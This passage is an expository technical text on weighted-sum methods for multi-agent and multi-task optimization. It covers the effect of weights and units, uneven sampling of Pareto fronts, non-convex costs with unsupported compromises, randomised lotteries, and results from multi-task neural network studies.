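The first inequality then shows that R(v) ≥ R(u), so the others' weighted total never falls. With two agents, agent 2's cost therefore cannot fall when agent 1's weight rises. With three or more, the costs of some of the others may fall. Adding a third agent with cost (w − 1)² to the running example gives w = 5/3 under equal weights. If agent 1's weight is three times that of each other agent, the decision moves to w = 1, agent 3's cost falls from 0.44 to 0, and agent 2's rises from 5.44 to 9.

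The lemma also requires the other weights to keep their ratios to one another. With the same three agents, weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 give w = 1.1, and weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 give w = 2.5. Agent 1's cost rises from 1.21 to 6.25 even though its weight increases, because agent 2's weight increases more while agent 3's falls.

### Units

Changing the unit of one cost has the same effect as changing its weight. If agent 2 reports ten times its cost, the equally weighted sum is proportional to w² + 10(w − 4)², and its minimiser moves from w = 2 to w = 40/11, or about 3.64. Agent 1's cost rises from 4 to 13.2, although neither agent's preferences have changed. Reporting agent 2's cost in cents instead of euros would move the minimiser to 3.96. Agents 1 and 2 would need weights of 10/11 and 1/11 to undo the tenfold change.

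A common precaution is to normalise the costs, for example by dividing each agent's cost by its highest value on the tradeoff curve. In the example, dividing agent 1's cost by 16 and agent 2's by 160 restores w = 2. But normalisation gives the same answer if agent 2 has not changed its units and really does lose ten times as much as agent 1 from the same error. It removes real differences in stakes along with arbitrary differences in units. Because we cannot tell the two apart from the costs alone, normalising is itself a choice of weights.

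### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points

To see the whole curve before choosing a point, someone might minimise the weighted sum for many evenly spaced weights. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain why the resulting points often cluster and leave gaps, even when the curve is convex. Each weight ratio gives the point where the curve has the matching slope. Many different weights therefore give nearly the same point where the slope changes quickly along the curve, while a small change in the weights moves the outcome a long way along it where the slope changes slowly.

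The running example is unusually well behaved, because equal steps in weight give equal steps in w. With the costs √(1 + w²) and √(1 + (w − 4)²), the weights that produce evenly spaced decisions are far from even:

| Decision w | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

The first step in w requires changing the weight by 0.32, and the last requires a change of only 0.03. Weights from 0.43 to 0.57 yield half of the Pareto-optimal decisions.

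Normalising the costs doesn't solve this. Frommann tested the weighted sum on a convex curve with both costs scaled to run from 0 to 1, where

c_2 = (4/3) [1/(1 + c_1)² − 1/4],

and selected a point for each of the 99 weights on c_1 from 0.01 to 0.99. The curve's slope runs only from −8/3 to −1/3. By the slope rule, every weight above 8/11 selects the end where c_1 = 0, and every weight of 0.25 or less selects the other end. Those two groups contain 52 of the 99 weights, so more than half of the calculations return one of two points.

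The problem also arises in robotics. In *Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) planned paths for a simple vehicle model, trading path length against passenger discomfort. Evenly spaced weights produced several almost identical paths and left a large gap in the tradeoff curve.

Their remedy is to choose the weights one at a time, each time adding the weight that the existing solutions represent worst. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the weighted sum exceeds its minimum when the agents reuse a decision calculated for different weights. In the running example, reusing the decision for π_1 = a when the right value is b causes a regret of 16(a − b)². Evenly spaced weights are therefore best there, but not for the vehicle.

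The minimum of the weighted sum is a concave function of the weights, because for each fixed decision the sum is linear in the weights, and the minimum is the lowest of these lines at each weight. Concavity bounds the regret without further optimisation. Suppose the agents have solved the example only for weights of 0 and 1, where the best decisions are w = 4 and w = 0 and both minima are 0. At equal weights either decision gives a sum of 8, and by concavity the true minimum is at least the average of the two known minima, which is 0. The regret is therefore at most 8, and its actual value is 4.

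Other methods aim to cover the curve itself evenly. *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* concentrates on regions that earlier weights missed. Botros and colleagues object that methods of this kind add a constraint to each new problem, which can make it harder to solve than the original weighted sum. *SURFACE* (2026) calculates how densely to sample the weights to give the resulting points a chosen distribution along the curve. For even coverage, the density must be proportional to the length of curve that each small range of weights covers. In the running example, this length is 32√(π_1² + π_2²) per unit of π_1, so about 1.4 times as many weights are needed near the ends as in the middle. For larger problems, finding these lengths may require computationally intensive sensitivity calculations, so *SURFACE* works from a finite sample of weights and their solutions.

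### Straight stretches and kinks

If part of the curve is straight, its slope is the same at every point, so every point on that part minimizes the weighted sum for the same ratio of weights. For example, the costs |w| and |w − 4| have a tradeoff curve that is the straight line from (0, 4) to (4, 0), so with equal weights all decisions from 0 to 4 tie. Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 select w = 0, and swapping them selects w = 4. No weights select w = 2 alone, although it is Pareto optimal and both costs are convex.

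In *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove that such ties are rare. For almost every vector of positive weights, all decisions that minimise the weighted sum have the same cost vector. "Almost every" means that the exceptional weights have zero total length for two agents, zero area for three, and so on. With two agents, at most countably many weight ratios are exceptional. The theorem holds without assuming convexity or continuity. For almost every weight vector with a finite minimum, the costs also approach the same limit along any sequence of decisions whose weighted sums approach the minimum.

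For two agents, the result follows from the monotonicity lemma. Let α be the ratio of agent 1's weight to agent 2's. As α rises, agent 1's cost at the minimisers never rises. If two minimisers for the same α give agent 1 different costs, its cost must drop by at least that difference as α passes this value. A function that never rises can have only countably many such drops, so these ties occur at only countably many ratios. There can still be infinitely many. Fornasier and colleagues construct a case with ties at the ratios 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, one for each straight piece of a curve.

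The theorem is of little help to agents who want a compromise from the middle of a straight stretch. Klemenc and Scagliotti point out that the one exceptional ratio can matter in practice, because no other ratio selects those points. The theorem also does not address how stable the outcome is near an exceptional ratio. With the two distances, changing π_1 by 0.002 can move the costs from one end of the curve to the other. An engineer who chose equal weights might then get either end, because small errors in the network's effective weights would decide the outcome.

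At a kink, where the curve has no single slope, the opposite happens and many weight ratios select the same point. *Efficient gradient calculation of the Pareto optimal curve in multicriteria optimization* attributes the insensitivity of some Pareto-optimal points to such kinks. Suppose agent 2 in the running example also incurs a penalty of 2|w − 2| for departing from a standard value of 2. The slope of the curve is then −1.5 just to the left of the point (4, 4) and −0.5 just to its right, so every π_1 from 1/3 to 0.6 gives exactly w = 2. Within this range, errors in the weights don't change the outcome, but an agent also gains nothing by negotiating a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

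### Two weight sweeps from 2026

Xu and Leung (2026), in *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control*, varied the weights in a simulated network of hospitals. Ten Canadian sites held 37,287 synthetic patient records and three American sites held 974. The sites fine-tuned a small language model, TinyLlama, and a server combined their updates. Xu and Leung varied the weight on the American minority from 0.1 to 14. (These weights do not add up to one.)

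Weights proportional to the number of records gave a loss, or prediction error, of 0.985 for the majority and 0.857 for the minority. A minority weight of 2.0 gave a loss of 0.981 for the majority and 0.340 for the minority. With minority weights above 10, the minority's loss was very low but the majority's exceeded 1.6. Xu and Leung chose 2.0 because the tradeoff curve bends most sharply there.

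If the results are taken at face value, the weight of 2.0 made both groups better off, so the starting point was not on the tradeoff curve. The monotonicity lemma leads to the same conclusion, because raising the minority's weight could not have lowered the majority's loss if training had minimised the weighted sum in both cases. Much of the minority's gain may therefore come from better training rather than from a better compromise.

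Another passage of the paper gives the majority's loss at the chosen weight as 0.9926, slightly worse than at the starting point. Even with this figure, the starting point does not minimise its own weighted sum. The groups' shares of the records are about 0.975 and 0.025. If each loss is an average over the group's records, the sum with these weights is 0.982 at the starting point and 0.976 at the chosen weight, supposedly a different compromise. In both versions, the majority's loss differs by less than 0.01 between the two points, which could be chance. The minority's loss falls by far too much for these discrepancies to matter.

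Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, studied agents that each choose one plan from a short list, such as a household's appliance schedule or a cyclist's trip. The agents minimise a weighted sum of three costs. Inefficiency measures how unevenly the combined plans load the system, discomfort is the average inconvenience to the agents, and unfairness is the standard deviation of that inconvenience. The agents form a tree and pass summaries up and down it. Every agent used the same weights. The researchers varied these in steps of 0.01 and tested all 5,151 combinations on energy, bike-sharing and synthetic datasets, with 1,000 agents in each.

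In the bike-sharing data, only 17 solutions (0.33%) were not dominated by another in the sweep. Exact minimisation with positive weights would have made every solution Pareto optimal, and only 300 of the weight combinations contain a zero. This suggests that the algorithm, which searches step by step through combinations of discrete plans, usually stopped short of the minimum, and that the results reflect this shortfall as well as the tradeoff.

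The units of the costs also affected the sweep. Inefficiency was orders of magnitude larger than the other two costs, so it dominated the sum until its weight was close to zero. Nikolíc and colleagues found that weights between 0.9 and 1 gave the best control over the tradeoff, so most settings in the grid produced nearly the same results. Dividing each cost by its typical size before the sweep would have spread the useful settings more widely.

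## Where convexity fails: missed compromises, sudden jumps and dependence on the starting point

With strongly convex costs, a small change in the weights moves the outcome a short way along the tradeoff curve. Without convexity, the curve can bulge away from the origin, and no choice of weights produces a point on the bulge. The outcome can also depend on where the agents start, because they follow gradients downhill and may stop at a local minimum.

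### Two bell-shaped costs

Let two agents have the costs

J_1(w) = 1 − exp(−(w − 1)²) and J_2(w) = 1 − exp(−(w + 1)²).

Each graph is an upside-down bell. Agent 1's cost is 0 at w = 1 and agent 2's is 0 at w = −1. Both costs flatten out towards 1 far from the minimiser, so a moderate departure from an agent's best decision raises its cost a lot, but bad and terrible decisions have almost the same cost. This is the one-parameter case of a test problem in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019).

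Each cost still rises with the distance from the agent's minimiser, as a squared distance does. By the same argument as in the convex example, the Pareto-optimal decisions are therefore exactly those from −1 to 1.

| Decision w | J_1(w) | J_2(w) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.491 |
| −0.5 | 0.895 | 0.221 | 0.558 |
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.895 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.491 |

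The even compromise, w = 0, has the highest average cost in the table. The agents' gradients there, −0.736 and 0.736, cancel, so it is a stationary point of the equally weighted sum. It is a local maximum because the sum curves downward there. In the two-agent plot, the tradeoff curve passes through (0.632, 0.632), while the straight line between its ends passes through (0.491, 0.491).

To see which decisions the weights can select, we set the weighted gradients to zero. For w between −1 and 1 this gives

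π_1/π_2 = exp(−4w) (1 + w)/(1 − w).

As w increases from −1 to 1, the right-hand side rises until w = −0.707, falls until w = 0.707 and then rises again. Where it rises, the stationary points are local minima of the weighted sum, and where it falls they are local maxima. For weights π_1 between 0.256 and 0.744 there are two local minima with a local maximum between them:

| π_1 | Global minimiser | Other local minimum | Local maximum |
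|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.987 | none | none |
| 0.4 | −0.973 | 0.930 | 0.206 |
| 0.49 | −0.959 | 0.955 | 0.020 |
| 0.51 | 0.959 | −0.955 | −0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.973 | −0.930 | −0.206 |
| 0.75 | 0.987 | none | none |

At π_1 = 0.5, the weighted sum has two global minima, at about −0.958 and 0.958. Every other weight gives a global minimiser even closer to one end of the Pareto-optimal range. The decisions between −0.958 and 0.958, which make up 96% of that range, are therefore unsupported, meaning that no weight makes them a global minimiser.

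The weighted-sum solution jumps as π_1 passes one half. Agent 1's cost is 0.979 at π_1 = 0.49 and 0.002 at 0.51. In the convex example, the same change in the weights moved w by only 0.08. Sweeping the weights to draw the tradeoff curve therefore gives two clusters of points with nothing in between. The same happened in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, where 100 weighted-sum runs produced only extreme solutions. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a tradeoff curve can consist of separate pieces, and that a weighted sum finds only the points on its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the curve.

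### Dependence on the starting point

A perfect optimiser would find the global minimiser, but agents that learn by gradient steps may settle elsewhere. Suppose the two agents use adapt-then-combine with equal weights, shares of 0.9 and 0.1, exact gradients and a step-size of 0.01. If both start at the same positive estimate, they settle at about 0.956 and 0.949. If both start at the same negative estimate, they settle at the mirror images of these points, so the starting point determines which agent gets nearly everything it wants.

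Agents that start close to the even compromise, w = 0, still move away from it. The distance between their average and w = 0 grows by about 0.7% per round at first, doubling roughly every 95 rounds, and the agents eventually reach one of the two minima.

Unequal weights move the local maximum in the table, which separates the two outcomes. A network with π_1 = 0.4 ends near 0.930 if it starts above 0.206, although the global minimum is near the other end. The rule that raising an agent's weight never raises its cost compares global minimisers, so it can fail when a network settles at another minimum. For example, agent 1's cost is 0.005 in a network with π_1 = 0.4 that starts at w = 0.5, but 0.976 in a network with π_1 = 0.6 that starts at w = −0.5.

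Past weights can matter for the same reason. Suppose π_1 starts at 1 and falls slowly while the agents keep adjusting their estimate. The estimate stays at the positive end until π_1 reaches 0.256, where the local minimum at w = 0.707 disappears, and then moves to −0.987. If π_1 rises again, the estimate does not return to the positive end until π_1 exceeds 0.744.

### Three assumptions about convexity

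The theory of weighted sums uses convexity in three places, and each assumption buys something different.

If the individual costs and the set of decisions are convex, every stationary point of the weighted sum is a global minimiser. The enlarged achievable set is also convex, so by the converse theorem every Pareto-optimal decision minimises some weighted sum.

A strongly convex weighted sum has a single minimum, which the network can approach from any starting point. Strong convexity for one set of weights implies nothing about which compromises other weights would reach.

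A convex enlarged achievable set is enough for the converse theorem, but it does not guarantee that an algorithm can find the minimisers. In the earlier example where the agents choose s and the shared decision is s³, the enlarged set is convex. But the slope of the weighted sum is zero at s = 0, which is agent 1's own optimum. Agents that start at a negative s and follow exact gradients in small enough steps therefore converge to s = 0, however much weight agent 2 has.

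A weighted sum can be strongly convex even though one of the costs is not convex. Take

J_1(w) = w² and J_2(w) = 1 − exp(−(w − 4)²).

The second derivative of J_1 is 2 everywhere. The second derivative of J_2 has a minimum of −4exp(−1.5) ≈ −0.893, at a distance of √1.5 from w = 4. The second derivative of the weighted sum is therefore at least 2π_1 − 0.893π_2. This bound is positive, and the sum is strongly convex, if agent 1's weight π_1 is above 0.309.

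These weights give a reliable answer but a poor compromise. With equal weights, the unique minimiser is w = 0.0000005, which is practically agent 1's own optimum and leaves agent 2 with a cost of almost exactly 1. The minimiser stays near 0 until π_1 falls to about 0.063, then jumps to 3.73, where agent 1's cost is 13.9 and agent 2's is 0.07. All decisions between 0.00001 and 3.73 are unsupported. Measuring agent 2's cost in another unit would change the value of π_1 at which the minimiser jumps, but the same decisions would remain unsupported.

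The analysis in *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* covers this pair when agent 1 has more than 31% of the effective weight. Chen and Sayed's earlier analysis does not apply to it, because it assumes that every individual cost is strongly convex.

The examples so far cover several combinations:

| Costs | Each cost convex | Positive weights with a strongly convex sum | Enlarged set convex |
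|---|---|---|---|
| w² and (w − 4)² | yes | all | yes |
| \|w\| and \|w − 4\| | yes | none | yes |
| s⁶ and (s³ − 4)² | no | none | yes |
| w² and 1 − exp(−(w − 4)²) | no | π_1 above 0.31 | no |
| the two bell-shaped costs | no | none | no |

### What networks can reach without convexity

Most guarantees for networks with non-convex costs concern two things, agreement between the agents and a small gradient of the weighted sum.

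Bianchi and Jakubowicz (2011), in *Convergence of a Multi-Agent Projected Stochastic Gradient Algorithm for Non-Convex Optimization*, prove both for noisy gradients and step-sizes that shrink towards zero. The agents choose from a bounded convex set, and their estimates converge to the set of Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, which extend stationary points to problems with constraints. The theorem also allows an agent to broadcast its estimate without waiting for a reply. The combination matrix is then not doubly stochastic in any single round, but it must be on average. If the agents with bell-shaped costs choose w between −2 and 2, the theorem guarantees that their estimates converge to the set {−0.958, 0, 0.958}.

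For the consensus algorithm with exact gradients, Zeng and Yin (2016), in *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent*, find that most results for convex costs survive apart from global optimality. With a constant step-size, the agents perform gradient descent on a penalised sum in which each has its own estimate and disagreement is costly. For two agents with equal weights, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a step-size of 0.01, this sum is

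J_1(w_1) + J_2(w_2) + 5(w_1 − w_2)².

Doubling the step-size halves the penalty, so the agents settle further apart. Zeng and Yin give no rate at which the cost approaches its global minimum when the costs are not convex, since it may never do so. They also assume that each cost grows without limit as w does, which the bell-shaped costs violate. Adding a small multiple of w² to each cost would satisfy this assumption.

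Results of this kind do not rule out ending at a local maximum such as w = 0. In *Distributed Learning in Non-Convex Environments*, Vlaski and Sayed (2019) address this problem for adapt-then-combine with a constant step-size μ and noisy gradients. In the first of the paper's two parts, they prove that after enough rounds the agents' estimates cluster around their average weighted by the Perron vector, even if the agents start near different local minima. The typical distance from this average is of order μ. The average follows gradient descent on the weighted sum, with small disturbances.

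The second part concerns points where the gradient is nearly zero but the sum curves downward in some direction by more than a threshold τ. At such a point, noise pushes the agents a little way in that direction, the slope carries them further, and the expected cost falls within a number of rounds of order 1/(μτ). Vlaski and Sayed combine this with the ordinary descent where the gradient is large to show that, with any chosen probability below 1, the network's average visits a point with a squared gradient of order μ and no downward curvature beyond τ. The bound on the number of rounds needed to reach such a point grows like 1/μ³, so halving the step-size μ multiplies it by eight.

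The theorem requires noise in a downhill direction, and a simulation by Vlaski and Sayed shows why. They train a neural network with two parameters, whose loss has two minima and a saddle point at (0, 0), where it curves upward in one direction and downward in another. The ordinary gradient noise vanishes at the saddle point, so agents that start there never leave. When they add artificial noise in the downhill direction, the agents leave together. In another run, agents that start at different points quickly cluster and then move together to one minimum.

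The two minima in this simulation are mirror images with the same cost, so it makes no difference which one the agents reach. With the bell-shaped costs, the two minima also give the same equally weighted sum, but one favours agent 1 and the other agent 2. The theorem requires the gradients of any two agents to differ by at most a fixed amount. It therefore covers the bell-shaped costs, whose gradients never exceed 0.86 in size, but not the pair of w² and one bell, because the gradient 2w grows without limit.

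Recent work has mostly improved how fast learners reach their goal, which is usually an ε-stationary point, a decision at which the expected squared gradient norm is at most ε. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) justifies this goal because global minima are generally intractable, while stationary points are attainable and often useful. For gradient tracking, *High-Probability Convergence in Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Gradient Tracking* (2026) proves a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. The bound's leading term shrinks like 1/√(NT) for N agents and T rounds, so twice as many agents bring it to the same size in half as many rounds. The shape of the network affects only smaller terms.

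*Decentralized Non-convex Stochastic Optimization with Heterogeneous Variance* (2026) lets each agent draw a number of samples suited to its own noise. If only a few agents are noisy, this can cut the total number of samples by a factor on the order of the number of agents. The paper proves that no method can do better in general.

Some methods reach a global minimum. Vlaski and Sayed cite guarantees for annealing, in which slowly shrinking noise lets the agents escape from local minima, but these hold only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Annealing would also bring the network no closer to the even compromise, because the global minimisers of the weighted sum are all near the ends.

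### Stationary points that are bad for everyone

The three exact stationary points of the equally weighted bell-shaped costs all lie between −1 and 1, so they happen to be Pareto optimal, but approximate stationary points need not be. At w = 4, the gradient of the average cost is only 0.0004 and its curvature is −0.002, so the point would pass a typical test of stationarity. Yet each agent's cost is almost 1 there, compared with 0.632 at w = 0. Agents that start at w = 4 with a step-size of 0.01 need about 50,000 rounds to reach w = 2.

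Exact local minima can be just as bad, as in the earlier example of two agents with the cost w³ − 3w. The convergence theorem of Biccari and colleagues therefore does not imply Pareto optimality, because it establishes convergence only to critical points.

Their theorem also covers only the version in which the numerical solver and the neural network share the same data. When the data are split, two computing units use a form of federated averaging, each updating its own copy of all the parameters. With one step per round, each round is exactly a gradient step on a weighted sum of the two objectives. With more steps, the copies drift apart before the coordinator averages them. Biccari and colleagues test the split-data version only numerically, so even its convergence to a critical point remains unproved.

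### Dented tradeoff curves in structural design

Engineers who design structures often meet trade-off curves with dents. In topology optimisation, a computer calculates where to put material in a given space. Two common objectives are volume, the amount of material, and compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives way under a load. The study by De Weer and colleagues begins with a problem small enough to solve exactly. The designer chooses one of three layouts, with two, four or eight bars, then sets each bar's thickness, which must stay above a minimum.

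For each layout, the problem is convex and has its own tradeoff curve. The eight-bar layout performs best at larger volumes, but its curve ends once every bar has reached the minimum thickness. As the volume falls, the best design switches to four bars at about 0.07 and to two bars at about 0.055. Compliance jumps at both switches, so the overall curve is broken as well as non-convex. Without a minimum thickness, the eight-bar layout would remain best throughout.

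If the designer can also move the joints, the curves for the three layouts extend further and cross. The overall curve is then continuous, with a kink at each crossing. These kinks point away from the origin, so no weights select them or the designs close to them. The kinks in the previous section pointed towards the origin, and many weights selected them.

De Weer and colleagues found the same pattern in larger problems, where a layout corresponds to the number and arrangement of holes in the structure. For a beam fixed at one end, 100 evenly spaced weights left a wide gap around a volume of 73%, where the design changed from one hole to three. Elsewhere, there was another gap where a slight change in the weights switched the design from an eight-bar to a twelve-bar layout. For an L-shaped part, they traded compliance against the highest stress in the material. The best designs all appeared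 to have three holes, but the curve still had a dent where the bars detach from the highly stressed inner corner, and the weighted sum left a large gap there.

The exact bar example is the strongest evidence that dents are real. In the larger problems, De Weer and colleagues used algorithms that find only local minima, and they say they cannot be certain of global optimality, so some gaps may reflect a failed search. By one common measure, the area of cost pairs dominated by the designs a method found, the weighted sum did about 3% worse than the best method for the L-shaped part. But it did best when they traded stiffness under a constant load against stiffness under a vibrating one.

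The follow-up study *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (De Weer and Deckers, 2026) points out that a weighted sum can recover some of the missing designs if the algorithm minimises it only locally. For the bell-shaped costs, global minimisation reaches only decisions within about 0.04 of either end. Local minimisation also reaches those between 0.707 and 0.958 and their mirror images, where the curve still bends slightly towards the origin. The decisions between −0.707 and 0.707 are not local minima for any weights.

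A designer can use this deliberately by starting from a known solution, changing the weights slightly and using the old solution as the next starting point. De Weer and Deckers call this continuation. The same process kept the agents at the positive end while π_1 fell to 0.256. To continue past that point, the algorithm has to follow saddle points or local maxima, which ordinary minimisers avoid. De Weer and Deckers therefore apply continuation to a different rule, which minimises one objective while limiting the other.

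A network of agents usually minimises only locally, so it may reach a compromise that a global optimiser would miss. Whether it reaches one depends on its starting point, which the weights do not control.

### Replacing a compromise with a lottery

Agents who cannot reach the middle of the curve can randomise between its ends. If they toss a fair coin to choose between w = −1 and w = 1, each has an expected cost of 0.491, compared with 0.632 at the even compromise. A lottery that picks w = 1 with probability q gives expected costs of 0.982(1 − q) for agent 1 and 0.982q for agent 2. As q varies, these trace the straight line between the ends of the curve.

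Allowing lotteries makes the achievable set convex, because it then includes every mixture of achievable cost vectors. In the bell-shaped example, lotteries dominate all the unsupported decisions in expected cost, and w = 0 is no longer Pareto optimal. The coin toss is also close to the best outcome that treats both agents equally. The equally weighted sum, which is the average of the two costs, has a minimum of 0.490, so no lottery can give both agents an expected cost below that.

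Weights still cannot determine the odds. With equal weights, every lottery between the two minimisers, −0.958 and 0.958, has the same weighted sum, and any other weights make one of them strictly better. The agents therefore have to agree on the probability separately. The same difficulty arises on a straight stretch of an ordinary tradeoff curve.

The repair is easy when decisions repeat. If the agents face the same choice 100 times and their costs add up, they can alternate between the ends without any randomness, and each agent's total cost is 49.1 instead of 63.2. A similar repair is possible in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the objective is usually the average result over many episodes. The agents can randomly draw one of two policies at the start of each episode, which makes their expected costs weighted averages of the two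 policies' costs.

To run the lottery, the agents would have to store both decisions and share a random number that selects one, because they must all use the same decision. Averaging estimates across the network does not by itself produce a lottery. If one agent holds w = 1 and the other w = −1, averaging gives w = 0, which is the compromise that the lottery was meant to avoid.

When a decision is made only once, such as the design of a bridge, the expected cost does little for the agent who loses the toss. That agent bears a cost of 0.982, and the other bears none. If each agent would leave the arrangement at any cost above 0.7, neither end is acceptable, but every decision between about −0.09 and 0.09 is. Randomising can also be objectionable when it treats similar cases differently. If two hospitals drew one of two prediction models at random for each patient, identical patients could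 get different predictions.

The advantage of a lottery also depends on how the agents measure their costs. If they used the squared distances (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², each agent would rank the decisions as before, but each agent's average cost would be 2 under the coin toss and only 1 at w = 0. The bell-shaped costs favour the lottery because they level off, so a decision far from an agent's minimiser is hardly worse than one at a moderate distance. Agents should therefore randomise only if their costs level off in this way and averaging them is meaningful, as it is for money or error rates.

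## What experiments with neural networks show about weighted sums

Real learners usually have thousands or millions of parameters, and a missed compromise may matter less for them than for two bell-shaped costs. Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. The shared part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers called features. Each task then has its own output part, or head, which turns the features into a prediction. Task k has a loss L_k, the error of its predictions on the training examples, and training minimises the weighted sum

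π_1 L_1 + ... + π_N L_N.

The N tasks correspond to the agents, and their losses to the individual costs. Each head is used for only one task, so the tasks conflict only over the shared part of the network.

Specialised methods adjust the weights or the gradients during training, for example by looking for steps that lower every loss. Papers introducing these methods typically report better results than with fixed weights.

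### A linear network with an unreachable compromise

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) ask when varying the weights can reach the whole tradeoff curve of a network whose shared part and heads are linear. All tasks use the same inputs and squared-error loss. The shared part computes q features for each input.

Suppose q = 1. The single feature has one value for each training example, so we can treat it as a vector. Only its direction matters, because each head can rescale it. Let s be the unit vector in that direction, and let y_k be the vector of the best predictions that a linear model could make for task k alone. The best that the head can do is to project y_k onto s. Apart from the error that no linear model can avoid, the loss is then

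L_k = ‖y_k‖² − (y_kᵀs)².

Letting s point in every direction produces the achievable set. Hu and colleagues show that the products y_kᵀs then trace the surface of an ellipsoid. The losses contain only the squares of these products, so positive and negative values count the same, which folds the ellipsoid onto itself. For N tasks, the achievable set is therefore a union of 2^(N−1) surfaces, or four for three tasks. The tradeoff surface can have a dent where these surfaces cross. A weighted sum can reach a crossing only if one set of weights matches the slopes of all the surfaces there, and usually none does.

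We can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome by varying the weights if we can flip the signs of some of the vectors y_k so that no two have a negative inner product. The flips don't matter because a head can reverse them. For q = N − 1, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. Hu and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and, under technical assumptions, necessary. For three tasks, they can drop those assumptions.

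Two tasks always meet the condition, because flipping one vector reverses the sign of the only inner product. With three tasks, each flip reverses two of the three signs, so the condition fails if exactly one or all three inner products are negative. If every pattern of signs were equally likely, the condition would hold half the time with three tasks, 1 time in 8 with four and 1 time in 64 with five. Hu and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation that the condition generally fails in practice. Their conclusion is less convincing for real tasks, which are not random. Developers often combine related tasks, and if the best predictions for all of them tend to rise and fall together, the condition holds for any number of tasks.

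Suppose three vectors y_1, y_2 and y_3 have length 1 and inner products of −0.2 with each other. Some directions s give losses of (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and by symmetry others give (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.2). A balanced outcome, with a loss of 0.64 for each task, is also Pareto-optimal, but no weights reach it. The three unequal outcomes average 0.6 for each task, so for any weights that add up to one, at least one of these outcomes has a weighted sum of 0.6 or less, while the balanced outcome has 0.64.

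The surfaces that cross at the balanced outcome have slopes that match the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). But minimising the weighted sum with the first of these gives losses of (0.4, 0.4, 1) instead of the balanced outcome, so the network learns nothing about the third task.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the same failure with vectors whose inner products are about −0.44. With those numbers, the balanced outcome, about 0.78 for each task, is not Pareto optimal, because (0.04, 0.76, 0.76) dominates it. For the balanced outcome to be Pareto optimal in this symmetric case, the inner products must be at least −1/3. The error in the illustration does not affect the theorem.

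They also tested the theorem on 40,000 examples of robot movements, using a network with one feature to predict three torques chosen to violate the condition. They calculated the exact minimiser for each of 100,000 random weight vectors, so poor training cannot explain the result. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the tradeoff surface, where one or two tasks do well, and left much of the centre empty. Two versions of a specialised method, multiple-gradient descent, found solutions in the centre.

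Hu and colleagues' plot of repeated runs makes these methods look more dependable than they were, because it shows only the runs in which no task's error exceeded 1. Of the 300 runs of each version, that left 198 for one and 240 for the other. Weighted sums also filled the gap once the network could choose at random between two solutions, and these random mixtures dominated the specialised solutions in expected error.

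### Networks large enough to fit every task

If the linear network has at least as many features as tasks, the tasks can all reach their lowest losses simultaneously. The tradeoff surface is then a single point, which any positive weights select. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. With m training examples and N tasks, Nm hidden units are enough for zero training loss on every task, which would be 120,000 units for the robot data. The proof gives each task its own block of m units, so the tasks share no hidden units.

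The separate heads are essential to this result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Small Towers Make Big Differences*, consider a network that can produce any predictions at all but has only one output for two tasks. If Y_1 and Y_2 are the target values of the tasks, the Pareto-optimal predictions lie on the line segment between them, and

√L_1 + √L_2 = ‖Y_1 − Y_2‖.

The running example with costs w² and (w − 4)² satisfies the same equation, with 4 on the right-hand side. A very large network therefore makes the curve convex, so weighted sums can reach every point on it, but the objectives still conflict. This would happen with two hospitals that assign different outcomes to identical patients. If their patients differ in the model's inputs, a large enough model can fit both hospitals' data.

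The conflict nearly vanishes in some real networks. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise 40 attributes in face photographs from the CelebA dataset. In one experiment they left out regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Minimising the equally weighted sum then quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, as did most of the specialised methods.

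### Training loss and test loss

A network that fits every training example may still do badly on new ones. Training loss cannot distinguish between networks for which it is zero, but their test losses, measured on examples not used in training, can differ widely.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks, each a combination of sine waves, with a few frequencies in common. As they added layers to the heads, the tradeoff curve for test loss first improved and then worsened. Enlarging the shared part or widening the network had similar effects. Their explanation is that a large network can learn each task separately and so loses the benefit of shared features. They then gave each task a second, much smaller head during training, which forces the shared part to learn features useful to both heads. This improved the tradeoff curve for test loss at every size they tried, and most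 for the larger networks.

Conversely, a conflict in training loss can disappear on new data. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained one model to translate English into French and Romanian, with 41 million French examples but only 610,000 Romanian ones. The training losses formed a clear tradeoff curve, but on test data a weight split of about 0.3 to 0.7 between the languages gave the best result for both. The specialised methods settled on nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. The weights mattered here mainly because they controlled how closely the model fitted the small Romanian dataset.

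### Fixed weights against specialised methods

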